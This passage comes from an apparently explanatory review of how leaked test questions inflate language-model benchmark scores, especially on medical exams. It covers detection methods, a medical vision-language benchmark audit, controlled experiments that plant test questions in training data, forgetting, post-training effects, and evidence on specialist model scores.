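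Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 subjects because one of these two models gave a significant result on them. The combined p-values for the other 43 were 0.014 for Llama 2, 0.011 for Mistral and 0.362 for Pythia. They read the first two as a hint of mild contamination rather than proof, since the exclusions were a rough fix. Across seven other benchmarks, the only significant result was for Mistral on a set of school science questions, and it was borderline given the number of tests. They urge dataset creators to shuffle the questions before release and to say so, which would make the test valid.

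A similar test uses the order of answer options within one question. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a method by Ni and colleagues that computes the probability a model assigns to a question with its options in each possible order. Four options have 24 orders, so a model with no bias toward any order would give the published one the highest probability about 4% of the time. MedQA's creators shuffled the options, so a bias toward the published order would suggest that a leak came from the benchmark file rather than an exam preparation site. A tester would need to leave out questions whose options have a natural order, such as rising doses of a drug.

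### Completing a question from memory

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, developed guided completion, a test that needs no token probabilities. The tester gives the model the names of the dataset and split and the beginning of an item, and asks it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. With the made-up gout question, the prompt might stop after "Three weeks ago he began". A model that writes the rest of the history word for word has almost certainly seen the question. If the prompt stops just before the last sentence, a correct completion is very weak evidence that the model has seen the question, because thousands of exam questions end the same way.

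Golchin and Surdeanu tried two rules for judging a split from ten random items:

- The first rule compares the completions with those from a prompt that leaves out the dataset's name. If naming the dataset brings the completions significantly closer to the original, the rule counts the split as contaminated.
- The second rule has GPT-4 look for matches, after seeing a few examples judged by people. One exact match or two near-exact matches are enough.

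The researchers applied both rules to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the splits of seven datasets, none of them medical. The second rule matched the judgments of two human experts in 27 of 28 cases, and its results suggested that GPT-4 had seen the test or validation splits of three datasets. The first rule matched the experts less often, and its results depended on the similarity measure. With one measure, it matched them in 13 of 14 cases for GPT-4 but only 7 of 14 for GPT-3.5.

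These figures show that GPT-4 can recognize a match about as well as a person. They don't measure how accurately the method detects contamination, because the experts had no access to the training data and judged the same completions by the same rule of one exact or two near-exact matches. Golchin and Surdeanu provided better evidence by training GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that had shown no contamination. Afterwards it reproduced at least one item exactly from each. But the training text included the names of the dataset and the split, as the prompt did. A page on an exam preparation site would not mention "the MedQA test split", so including that name in the prompt might do little to make a model reproduce text from the page.

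Knowledge of a dataset's conventions might explain an improvement when the prompt names the dataset, although Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain it. In their example, GPT-4 received a sentence about a dog that chased a cat up a tree and a label saying that the second sentence follows from the first. It correctly produced "The cat waited at the top." The second sentence in that dataset usually repeats part of the first with the pronoun replaced. A model that knows this convention from papers about the dataset could often produce the right sentence without having seen the item. Long patient histories are much harder to guess in this way.

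A failed completion is weak evidence that a question is new. A model can recognize the right answer to a question that it can't recite, and a chatbot's safeguards may stop it from reproducing copyrighted text. A test of only ten items can also miss the questions a model has memorized. If a model can recite 5% of a benchmark, a random sample of ten will include none of those items 60% of the time. If it can recite 20%, the sample will still miss them all 11% of the time.

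*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* also describes a test in which the model must answer a question after part of its text has been removed. A correct answer suggests that the model recognized the item, but only if the remaining text and the options do not reveal the answer.

### Guessing a hidden option

A model that was not trained on a multiple-choice question is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of its wrong answers. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, hid one wrong option of each question and asked the model to fill it in, given the question, the correct answer and the other wrong options. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, its rate rose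 to nearly 100%.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that the method responds to contamination, but not how often an uncontaminated model can guess the hidden option. Suppose the options of the gout question are hydrochlorothiazide, amlodipine, losartan and lisinopril, and the tester hides the last. A model that knows the common blood pressure drugs has a good chance of naming lisinopril without having seen the question. Deng and colleagues removed questions with closely related options for this reason. But writers of medical exams choose wrong options that are related to the right one, so a strict filter would remove most of the test, and a loose one would leave many options that a model can guess from medical knowledge.

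A more recent use of the method shows how misleading its results can be. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases and got at least half of its words in 45.8%. In a separate task, they correctly filled in one long word missing from the question 47.4% of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorized if the model passed either task by these standards. This gave a figure of 72.5%, and they concluded that the models had memorized the vast majority of the sampled questions.

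The data do not support this. People routinely fill in a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and so do language models, which train on a very similar task. Reddy M and Karmakar compared the results with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, but they needed to compare them with the success rate on questions the models had never seen. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%) but no exact match in either task. They interpret this as a special kind of memory that keeps concepts but not wording. A scoring problem seems more likely, since long answers can contain half of an option's words without matching it exactly. In another of their experiments, DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely more than guessing would give.

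*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) does compare three existing benchmarks with newly generated questions, which cover corporate finance, personal finance and machine learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess a hidden answer option from a prompt that showed only the options before it. All three guessed far fewer hidden options correctly in the new questions. Contamination of the older benchmarks would explain this, but so would a difference in how the question writers chose wrong options. Unpublished questions by the same writers would be a better comparison, but dataset inference has the same problem of needing such questions.

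Some researchers also use these tests to certify that a model is uncontaminated. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran the block version of the order test, option guessing and Min-K% on 14 models and four benchmarks to choose model-benchmark pairs to treat as uncontaminated. Three negative results are stronger evidence than one, but all three methods can miss a benchmark that appeared in the training data only once or only in paraphrase.

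### An audit of medical image questions

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) is the most thorough check of such methods on medical benchmarks. It covers vision-language models, which take an image and a question about it. The main benchmarks were SLAKE (1,061 questions in English), PathVQA (6,719 questions about pathology images) and VQA-RAD (451 questions about radiology images). The paper also used 4,999 questions from a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, which offers only a training split.

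They tested three general models (InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision) and two medical ones (CheXagent and MedGemma). Their baselines were BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two general models from 2023 with no documented training on medical image questions. The table gives p-values for the order test, based on 10,000 shuffles. A dash means no value was listed.

| Model | OmniMedVQA copy | SLAKE | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
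|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 0.0001 or less | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.139 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0001 or less | 0.0005 | 0.990 | 0.585 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.0008 | 0.443 | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| CheXagent | 0.0001 or less | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| MedGemma | 0.0028 | – | – | – |
| BLIP-2 (baseline) | 1.000 | 0.31 | 0.0016 | – |
| InstructBLIP (baseline) | – | 0.97 | 1.000 | 0.91 |

LLaVA-OneVision's low value on PathVQA first looked like contamination, but BLIP-2's was even lower. When Xu, Wu and Ryu sorted the questions by hash, which puts them in an effectively random order, the signal disappeared in both models. They concluded that the signal came from PathVQA's original question order, probably with questions about the same textbook image next to each other, and withdrew their earlier claim of contamination.

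The other PathVQA values support this conclusion. A p-value of 1.000 means that the published order scored worse than almost every shuffle, which is as surprising as a value near zero. Five of the six values are either below 0.01 or at least 0.99, but by chance only about one in fifty would be. The order of PathVQA therefore affects the test, raising the result for some models and lowering it for others. If the researchers had used only InstructBLIP as a baseline, its value of 1.000 would have looked like a clean result, and the false alarm would have gone uncorrected.

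This matters for OmniMedVQA, where the test was significant for all five medical and general models and BLIP-2 was the only baseline. MedGemma's result is not significant after the strictest correction for the audit's 27 comparisons, but the other four are. Xu, Wu and Ryu consider these results their strongest evidence of leaked text and advise treating the public copy as contaminated. However, BLIP-2's value is again 1.000, which suggests that this file has an informative order too. OmniMedVQA combines dozens of older datasets, and the copy may list them one after another.

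Xu, Wu and Ryu also sorted the questions by answer length, and the same five models again gave significant results while BLIP-2 did not. Nobody is likely to have trained these models on OmniMedVQA in that order, so something other than memory of a sequence must be producing the results. The researchers instead take BLIP-2's negative result as a sign that answer length does not explain the original finding.

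Their version of the test may be the cause. They write that anyone can recalculate a p-value from one saved score per question without running the model again. This would not work in Oren and colleagues' test, where the probability of each question depends on the questions before it. The audit therefore seems to measure whether high and low scores form a pattern along the file. These p-values are poor evidence that OmniMedVQA leaked, although it may well have, since it has been freely available for years.

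Qwen2.5-VL's result on SLAKE is more convincing. Both baselines and the other three models gave unremarkable values, so there is no sign that SLAKE's question order alone affects the test. The signal disappeared when the researchers reordered the questions, and the original result remains significant at the 5% level after correction for 27 comparisons. However, it is a single result from an unusual version of the test. No model showed a signal on VQA-RAD, which Xu, Wu and Ryu recommend as the safer benchmark, but with only 451 questions, it also provided the least data for the test.

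### How a comparison between models went wrong

The audit also used Min-K%++, the score based on a text's least likely tokens, to look for individual questions that were suspiciously easy for a model. For each question, the researchers subtracted the other models' median score from the tested model's score. They treated a difference above 100 on more than 5% of the questions as a warning. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision both exceeded 100 on about 24% of the questions. The 25 questions with the highest scores were the same for both models, although less than one shared question would be expected by chance. This looked like strong evidence that the two models had trained on the same leaked data.

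The researchers then added BLIP-2 to the comparison. It exceeded 100 on 19.8% of the questions, compared with 19.2% for CheXagent and 19.6% for LLaVA-OneVision, and had the same top 25.

The explanation is that the models' scores fall in very different ranges. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL had low scores on all of SLAKE. Suppose an easy yes-or-no question scores 200 in CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision but only 10 in the other two. For CheXagent, the other three scores are 10, 10 and 200, with a median of 10, so the difference is 190 even without contamination. Adding BLIP-2 at 200 raises the median to 105 and reduces the difference to 95. In the real data, CheXagent's largest difference also fell by about half, from about 3,400 to about 1,700.

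Xu, Wu and Ryu confirmed this with simulated scores that contained no contamination. A clean model with a wide range of scores never triggered the warning until the comparison included two models with a narrow range, and then it triggered the warning every time. In the real data, the warnings all came from questions with a fixed set of short answers, such as "yes", "no" or the name of an organ. The researchers advise against using either comparison without an outside baseline.

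### Similar images, different patients

Images can leak as well as text, so the audit compared the benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The researchers used two image models to turn every picture into a list of numbers, then looked for pairs with unusually close lists. They set the cutoff for closeness so that only 1% of the figures in the collection had another figure that close.

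In SLAKE, 19 images (19.8%) had a very close neighbour in the collection with the less strict image model, and 4 (4.2%) did with the stricter one. The rates for VQA-RAD were 4.9% and 0.9%. None of the 2,000 paintings or 2,000 ordinary photographs had such a neighbour, so the method does not find close matches for just any picture.

Xu, Wu and Ryu compared all 20 images that either model had picked out with their neighbours and found only one possible duplicate, so there is little evidence that a fifth of the benchmark's images had leaked. The other 19 pairs showed the same type of scan from the same angle, but of different patients. Image models rate all frontal chest X-rays as very similar. The researchers do not present their comparison as a radiologist's review, but differences in anatomy and in the dates and markers on the images made most cases clear.

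They also checked whether the models assigned higher probability to the correct answers for these images, which account for 247 of SLAKE's questions. The average log-probability per answer token was higher for these images in Qwen2.5-VL (by 0.27), LLaVA-OneVision (0.03) and BLIP-2 (0.03), and lower in CheXagent (0.22) and InternVL3 (0.14). The models showed no consistent advantage, but a comparison of about 20 images could miss a moderate one. The comparison also measures the probability of correct answers rather than how often the models answered correctly.

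### Controls for a contamination test

Nearly every striking result in the audit shrank or disappeared once the researchers added a control, and the same controls can be used for text benchmarks. The most useful control is a baseline model that cannot have seen the data, either because its training data ends before the benchmark appeared or because, as with BioMedLM, it comes from a documented collection that excludes the benchmark. Choosing a model with no documented medical training is a weaker safeguard. BLIP-2, for example, is newer than SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, so its training data from the web could have included them. The PathVQA results show why one baseline is not enough and why a p-value close to 1 should be treated as a warning about the dataset.

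Reordering the questions is a second check on the order test. A random order can't distinguish memory of the file from an effect of how the file is arranged, because a result caused by either should disappear. Sorting the questions into an order that no model has trained on is more informative, because any significant result must then be a false alarm. For methods that look for similar texts or images, a person has to check the matches, ideally a clinician if the benchmark is medical.

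These controls guard against false alarms, but a test can also miss real contamination. *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi‑Modal Semantic Perturbations* reports that existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results on open vision-language models deliberately trained on popular benchmarks. Before trusting a negative result on a medical benchmark, a tester can train a similar model on the same questions and check that the method detects the contamination.

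## What controlled experiments show about exposure and scores

Researchers can measure how much exposure to test questions raises a model's score by deliberately training it on some of them. If they choose these questions at random, the questions are as hard on average as the rest of the test, so a consistent difference in accuracy between the two groups must come from the exposure. Searches of real training data lack this control because the questions found there weren't chosen at random.

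### More copies, larger models

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that earlier research on the Chinchilla model had found most efficient. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the text. About a fifth of the questions came from MMLU. They inserted different groups of questions 4, 12, 32 or 144 times and left out another 10,000 questions. (The paper gives both 32 and 36 for the third group.) The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

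| Parameters | Left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data raised accuracy by 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. In preliminary tests, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was too little to measure reliably.

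Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) extended such experiments to models with 8 billion parameters in *Hubble*. They trained pairs of models on the same 100 or 500 billion tokens, but inserted test questions 1 to 256 times into the text for one model in each pair. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized questions after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models did. In the runs with 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA (factual questions) and on HellaSwag and PIQA (common sense).

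The benefit was narrow. Accuracy on unplanted questions from the same benchmarks mostly stayed the same, though it fell on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. When Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested the model on the same items in fill-in-the-blank form, the model did worse the more copies they had planted. Planting paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help the model answer the originals.

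### Later training and forgetting

All these gains shrink if the model then trains on enough other text. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies added 15 points in their smallest model, but when they spread the same 12 copies across 15 times as much text, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

To see how this happens, they planted all the copies while the model was between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter into training. After another 20 tokens per parameter of clean text, the model still had an advantage on every group of planted questions. After 100, it had no advantage on any group, including the questions planted 144 times.

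Training on clean text removed the effect of contamination only when the text was new. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens in a second run, the model's loss on the planted questions stayed below its loss on the others.

They also added four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of the gain. The gain was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two. OLMo-1B lost its gain along almost the same curve with about a sixth of the text, in line with its smaller size, so the gain seems to take proportionally more text to remove in a larger model.

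Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. The share of an early update that survives is the product of

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

over all later steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step keeps 99.997% of what was there before. About 47% of an update is left after 25,000 steps, and 5% after 100,000. Measured forgetting in the smallest model was faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use the formula as a cautious estimate for runs that they could not afford to repeat. They conclude that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and the much larger Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates rest on the assumption that forgetting works the same way in models thousands of times larger.

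*Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a later replication, used the same benchmark questions and also found substantial forgetting. But questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage after 100 tokens per parameter of further training. The paper suggests that this may be because the groups of questions differed systematically. Testing a clean model on the same groups would show whether they did.

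### The contamination paradox

By 2025 the evidence seemed contradictory. Several experiments had found large gains that grew with model size and the number of copies, while Bordt and colleagues had found that the gains could disappear under the long training that is now standard. *The Contamination Paradox* proposes that both results follow from a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and its incentive to memorize. The argument can be set out in four steps:

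1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the training text.
2. Memorizing a test lowers the loss only on the test's own tokens, so the effect on the average depends on their share of the text. This share is the dose.
3. A larger model has more room to store passages that make up only a small share.
4. If developers add fresh text without adding copies of the test, the dose falls, and so does the incentive to memorize it.

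As a formula,

dose = copies × tokens in the test ÷ all training tokens

Ten copies of a 200,000-token test are 0.02% of a 10-billion-token run but only 0.002% of a 100-billion-token run.

Bordt and colleagues' results roughly fit the idea that the gain depends on the ratio of copies to training text. Twelve copies in 15 times the usual amount of text is the same ratio as 0.8 copies in the usual amount. Since four copies added 6 points, 0.8 copies should add about 1 point, which would be hard to detect, and they detected no gain. The Hubble models also fit, since they memorized less of the same planted text when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. But the relation is not exact. When Bordt and colleagues doubled the usual amount of text for their smallest model, which halved the ratio, the gain from 12 copies rose from 15 points to 18.

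Dose alone does not predict the score gain when the copies are bunched together. In the forgetting experiment, the model was trained on 144 copies early and on seven times the usual amount of text by the end. That is the same dose as about 21 copies in the usual amount of text. According to the table above, it should add between 15 and 38 points, but the actual gain was zero.

The Hubble models show the same thing more directly. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied only the timing of the planted texts. When the texts appeared in the first quarter of training, the final model had memorized none of them. When they appeared in the last quarter, it had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Dose explains much of the disagreement about long training runs, but accurate prediction also requires knowing when the copies appeared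 and whether the text after them was new.

The two groups disagree about how the timing of exposure affects scores. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training, and smaller gains for those seen mostly near the end. But they placed the copies at random and grouped the questions afterwards by where their copies fell, whereas Wei and colleagues put every copy in the last quarter of training, which is a stronger test of late exposure.

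### Answers that a model has to write out

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rate the right option above a few others. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead studied MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require full solutions. They added up to 3,162 copies of the problems and their worked solutions to the training text of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained without any. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

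The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the largest model's training text. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, four copies of a set of multiple-choice questions made up about 0.01% of the training text and raised the score of a model with 774 million parameters by 16 points. The models and subjects differ, but raising scores seems to take far more exposure when the test requires written solutions.

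Length is one reason, because a model that recites a solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it completes a 20-token answer 82% of the time and a 400-token answer 2% of the time. In practice the probability tends to rise as the recitation goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at the *t*-th token as

*E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*)

where *E* is the part that never goes away. If *E* is well above zero, the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the later tokens become so certain that a model can recite solutions of almost any length.

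Scores also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies, but cut those of the most contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Clean models also lose accuracy at high temperature, so a drop is a sign of memorization only if it is larger than that of a comparable clean model.

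When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less, which shows that the models had memorized the solutions. But models this small can't do competition maths at all, and a more capable model might learn something general from the same solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues used results from models of different sizes, all trained without the test, to estimate the lowest loss on MATH that any amount of such training could reach. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test had a lower loss than that. But the estimate extrapolates from a few very small models, and one copy may have taught the contaminated models how MATH solutions are usually laid out as well as the content of the test. One copy did not measurably improve their scores.

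Answer length may do little to protect open-ended medical questions from contamination. The answer to a diagnostic case is often a few words, which a model can reproduce from memory much more easily than a page of algebra.

### What post-training brings back

Most developers continue with instruction tuning or other post-training before they release a model. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested whether the effect of leaked test questions returns during post-training after it has faded. They trained four existing models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion) on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. For the contaminated versions, they planted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions in the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions' accuracy jumped at first, but by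 the end of this training they scored about the same as the clean versions.

They then trained both versions on the official training questions, which contained no test items, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the answers are scored by fixed rules, and training makes the better ones more probable. After either method, the contaminated versions again scored higher, usually by 2 to 4 points, so the leaked questions had still been affecting the models even when there was no difference in their scores.

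After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models' additional advantage was limited to the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two related tests that had not been leaked, though by a smaller margin. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the models had learned something useful from the leaked questions, which were high-quality and planted in the same format as the evaluation. In larger models, the advantage was more concentrated on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning and less so after reinforcement learning.

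GSMPlus is an imperfect comparison for maths because it consists of altered GSM8K questions, and a model that has memorized the originals might have an advantage on the altered versions. HumanEval is better in this respect because it is a separate set of programming tasks.

The gaps are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at an accuracy near 50%, the method Kocyigit and Yildirim used gives a margin of error of almost 4 points for the difference between two models. They trained each version only once, and their margins leave out the variation between training runs. The gap appeared in nearly every model, which is better evidence than any single result.

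Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. After they trained their models on MATH's official training problems, loss on the test problems fell for models contaminated with fewer than 10 copies of those test problems, but rose for models with more. In the heavily contaminated models, forgetting memorized solutions raised the loss more than improved skill lowered it. This fits the other study, which used only five copies.

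Developers of medical models commonly use supervised fine-tuning on official exam questions, so a contamination check made before that step could miss a leak that affects the final score. Some developers instead use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* found that distillation removed most of the advantage from leaked test data, but removed less when a benchmark's training and test questions differed widely. Distillation may therefore be less effective for MedMCQA, whose splits come from different exams, than for MedQA.

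### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Training on semantic duplicates of some benchmark questions can also affect scores on other questions. Spiesberger and colleagues, who had found such duplicates throughout Olmo 3's training data, split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half, using reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the answers. Then they tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related control benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories.

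| Benchmark | Fine-tuning material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Newly generated versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
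| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Rewritten versions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, so memory of individual puzzles can't explain the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning the model gets better at the benchmark but not at related tests. The control result is weak evidence that the model doesn't improve on related tests, since Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the control test. A stronger teacher model produced larger gains, so some of the improvement also came from the teacher's reasoning.

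On MBPP, by contrast, fine-tuning on exact copies of tasks mainly raised scores on those tasks. Fine-tuning on rewritten versions raised scores on both halves of the benchmark and added 12 points on the control, HumanEval, which looks more like a real improvement in programming. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test. Fine-tuning on texts that only resembled the benchmark questions did not produce comparable gains on any of the three benchmarks.

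In a second experiment, the researchers used a rate of duplication they considered realistic. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three base models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle in the seen half. The table shows how far ahead the second version of each model was after ten passes.

| Model | Lead on seen half | Lead on unseen half |
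|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Olmo 3 leads on the unseen half partly because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

The rate is more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated it from MBPP, whose beginner exercises have many close equivalents online, but they found no natural duplicates of MuSR puzzles. The models also trained on four versions of each seen puzzle over ten passes, which makes 40 exposures per puzzle. Still, the results show that training on a few hundred rewritten questions can raise the score on the rest of a test.

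### An inference about specialist models

These results suggest that a medical, legal or financial model trained on a repeated domain corpus is at higher risk from contamination than a general model, because its training data contains more copies of the test questions per billion tokens and it has less new text afterwards to make it forget them. None of the experiments trained such a model.

Suppose a general training corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains five copies of an exam question. A medical filter reduces the corpus to 10 billion tokens but keeps all five copies, and the developers train on the filtered corpus for four epochs. The table compares these hypothetical runs with two of the experiments.

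| Training run | Copies seen | Tokens | Copies per billion tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model (made up) | 5 | 15 trillion | 0.0003 | – |
| Specialist model (made up) | 20 | 40 billion | 0.5 | – |
| Bordt and colleagues, 774 million parameters | 4 | 15.5 billion | 0.26 | 16 points |
| Kocyigit and Yildirim, before post-training | 5 | 25 billion | 0.2 | About 0 |

The specialist run has 1,500 times as many copies per billion tokens as the general run, and about twice as many as the experiment that produced a 16-point gain. Its copies also recur until the last pass, and the model has already seen much of the text between them. This resembles the run in which Bordt and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens and forgetting stalled.

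Kocyigit and Yildirim's result is a reason for caution. Like most specialist developers, they continued training an existing model, and they used a low learning rate. The test copies in their training data had no lasting effect on the score until post-training, although 23 billion tokens of other text followed them. A low learning rate also reduces the effect of each exposure. Strong models have less to gain, since one that already answers 85% of a test correctly can rise by at most 15 percentage points.

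A direct test would start from one general model and a set of unpublished medical questions. Researchers would plant a random selection in medical text 1, 4 or 16 times and leave out the rest. They would train several versions of the model on the same number of tokens. The versions would differ in whether the copies appear early or late in training, and in whether the surrounding text is fresh medical text or a small corpus that repeats. Researchers would then fine-tune every version on ordinary exam questions and compare its accuracy on planted and omitted questions. If the inference is right, the gain should be largest when the copies appear late and in repeated text. With 1,000 questions in each group and accuracy near 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points.

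Developers could build a smaller version of this test into their normal training. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose planting some test questions at known rates and using them to correct the score on the others. For each question, the corrected result is

*m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*

Here *m* is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, *c* is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with *m* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.4 counts as 0.46 instead of 1. The corrected score is the average over all questions.

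Wei, Li and colleagues tried this on simulated tests of 500 questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models. About ten planted questions were enough to calibrate *m*, but estimating *c* took much more data. The method also depends on how well the model's loss separates planted questions from unplanted ones. For MMLU questions, the AUC was 1.00 at 64 or more copies, 0.72 at 16 and only 0.53 at one. The method would therefore work best for a specialist model that had been trained on the leaked questions many times.

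## Evidence on the scores of specialist models

Experiments with planted questions show that leaks can raise a score, but not how much they have inflated any published score. Outside researchers estimate this by hiding or changing parts of the exam questions, comparing the specialist with a general model, or comparing results on old and new exams. Most of this evidence is medical, with a little from law. It gives few signs that leaked questions add more than a few points to the scores of current medical models, although these tests could miss a larger effect. The evidence that the models depend on the multiple-choice format is much clearer.

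### Reconstructing questions from their options

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 current models on 3,076 medical questions: the whole MedQA test set, 1,000 MedMCQA development questions, 500 PubMedQA questions and 303 Medbullets questions. Most of the analysis covers 12 of the models, two of which are specialists, the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's MedGemma.

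To test whether the models had memorized the questions, the researchers showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the matching question. Another language model judged whether the attempt matched the original. The researchers left out PubMedQA, whose options are always yes, no and maybe. The strongest general models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions. MedGemma 27B reconstructed 17.9% and MedGemma 4B 15.5%, similar to general models of comparable accuracy.

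All 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, by 7.4 points on average (88.4% against 81.0%). The gap was 8.2 points for MedGemma 27B and 9.5 for MedGemma 4B. If leaks caused the whole gap, they would have inflated each MedGemma model's score by about 1.5 points, according to the formula for overlapping questions (the share of questions times the accuracy gap). The inflation could be higher, because a leak may also help a model answer a question that it can't reconstruct.

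Leaks probably don't explain most of the gap. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 of the accepted reconstructions, ten from each model. Both runs rated 107 of them as questions a model could infer from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. For example, a model shown the four blood pressure drugs from the made-up gout question could reasonably guess that the question asks which one causes a certain side effect. Both rated another 10 as not really matching the original, and neither found a reconstruction with a distinctive detail of the original question. But this check is fairly weak, because the models were prompted to keep their questions minimal and not to invent patient details.

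The researchers also tested 180 questions with guided completion, in which the model continues a question from its first half. They ran the test with and without naming the dataset in the prompt. The completions' average overlap with the real second half was practically the same (22.4 and 22.3 on the ROUGE-L scale of 0 to 100). Only 10 of 2,160 completions came close to the original wording when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 of 2,160 when it didn't.

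The most informative control compares different models on the same question. Questions about standard facts are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, which could produce the 7.4-point gap even if the models had memorized nothing. If memorization were responsible, models that can reconstruct a given question should also answer it correctly more often than models that can't. They did not, with an odds ratio of 1.07 (1 means no link) and a p-value of 0.43.

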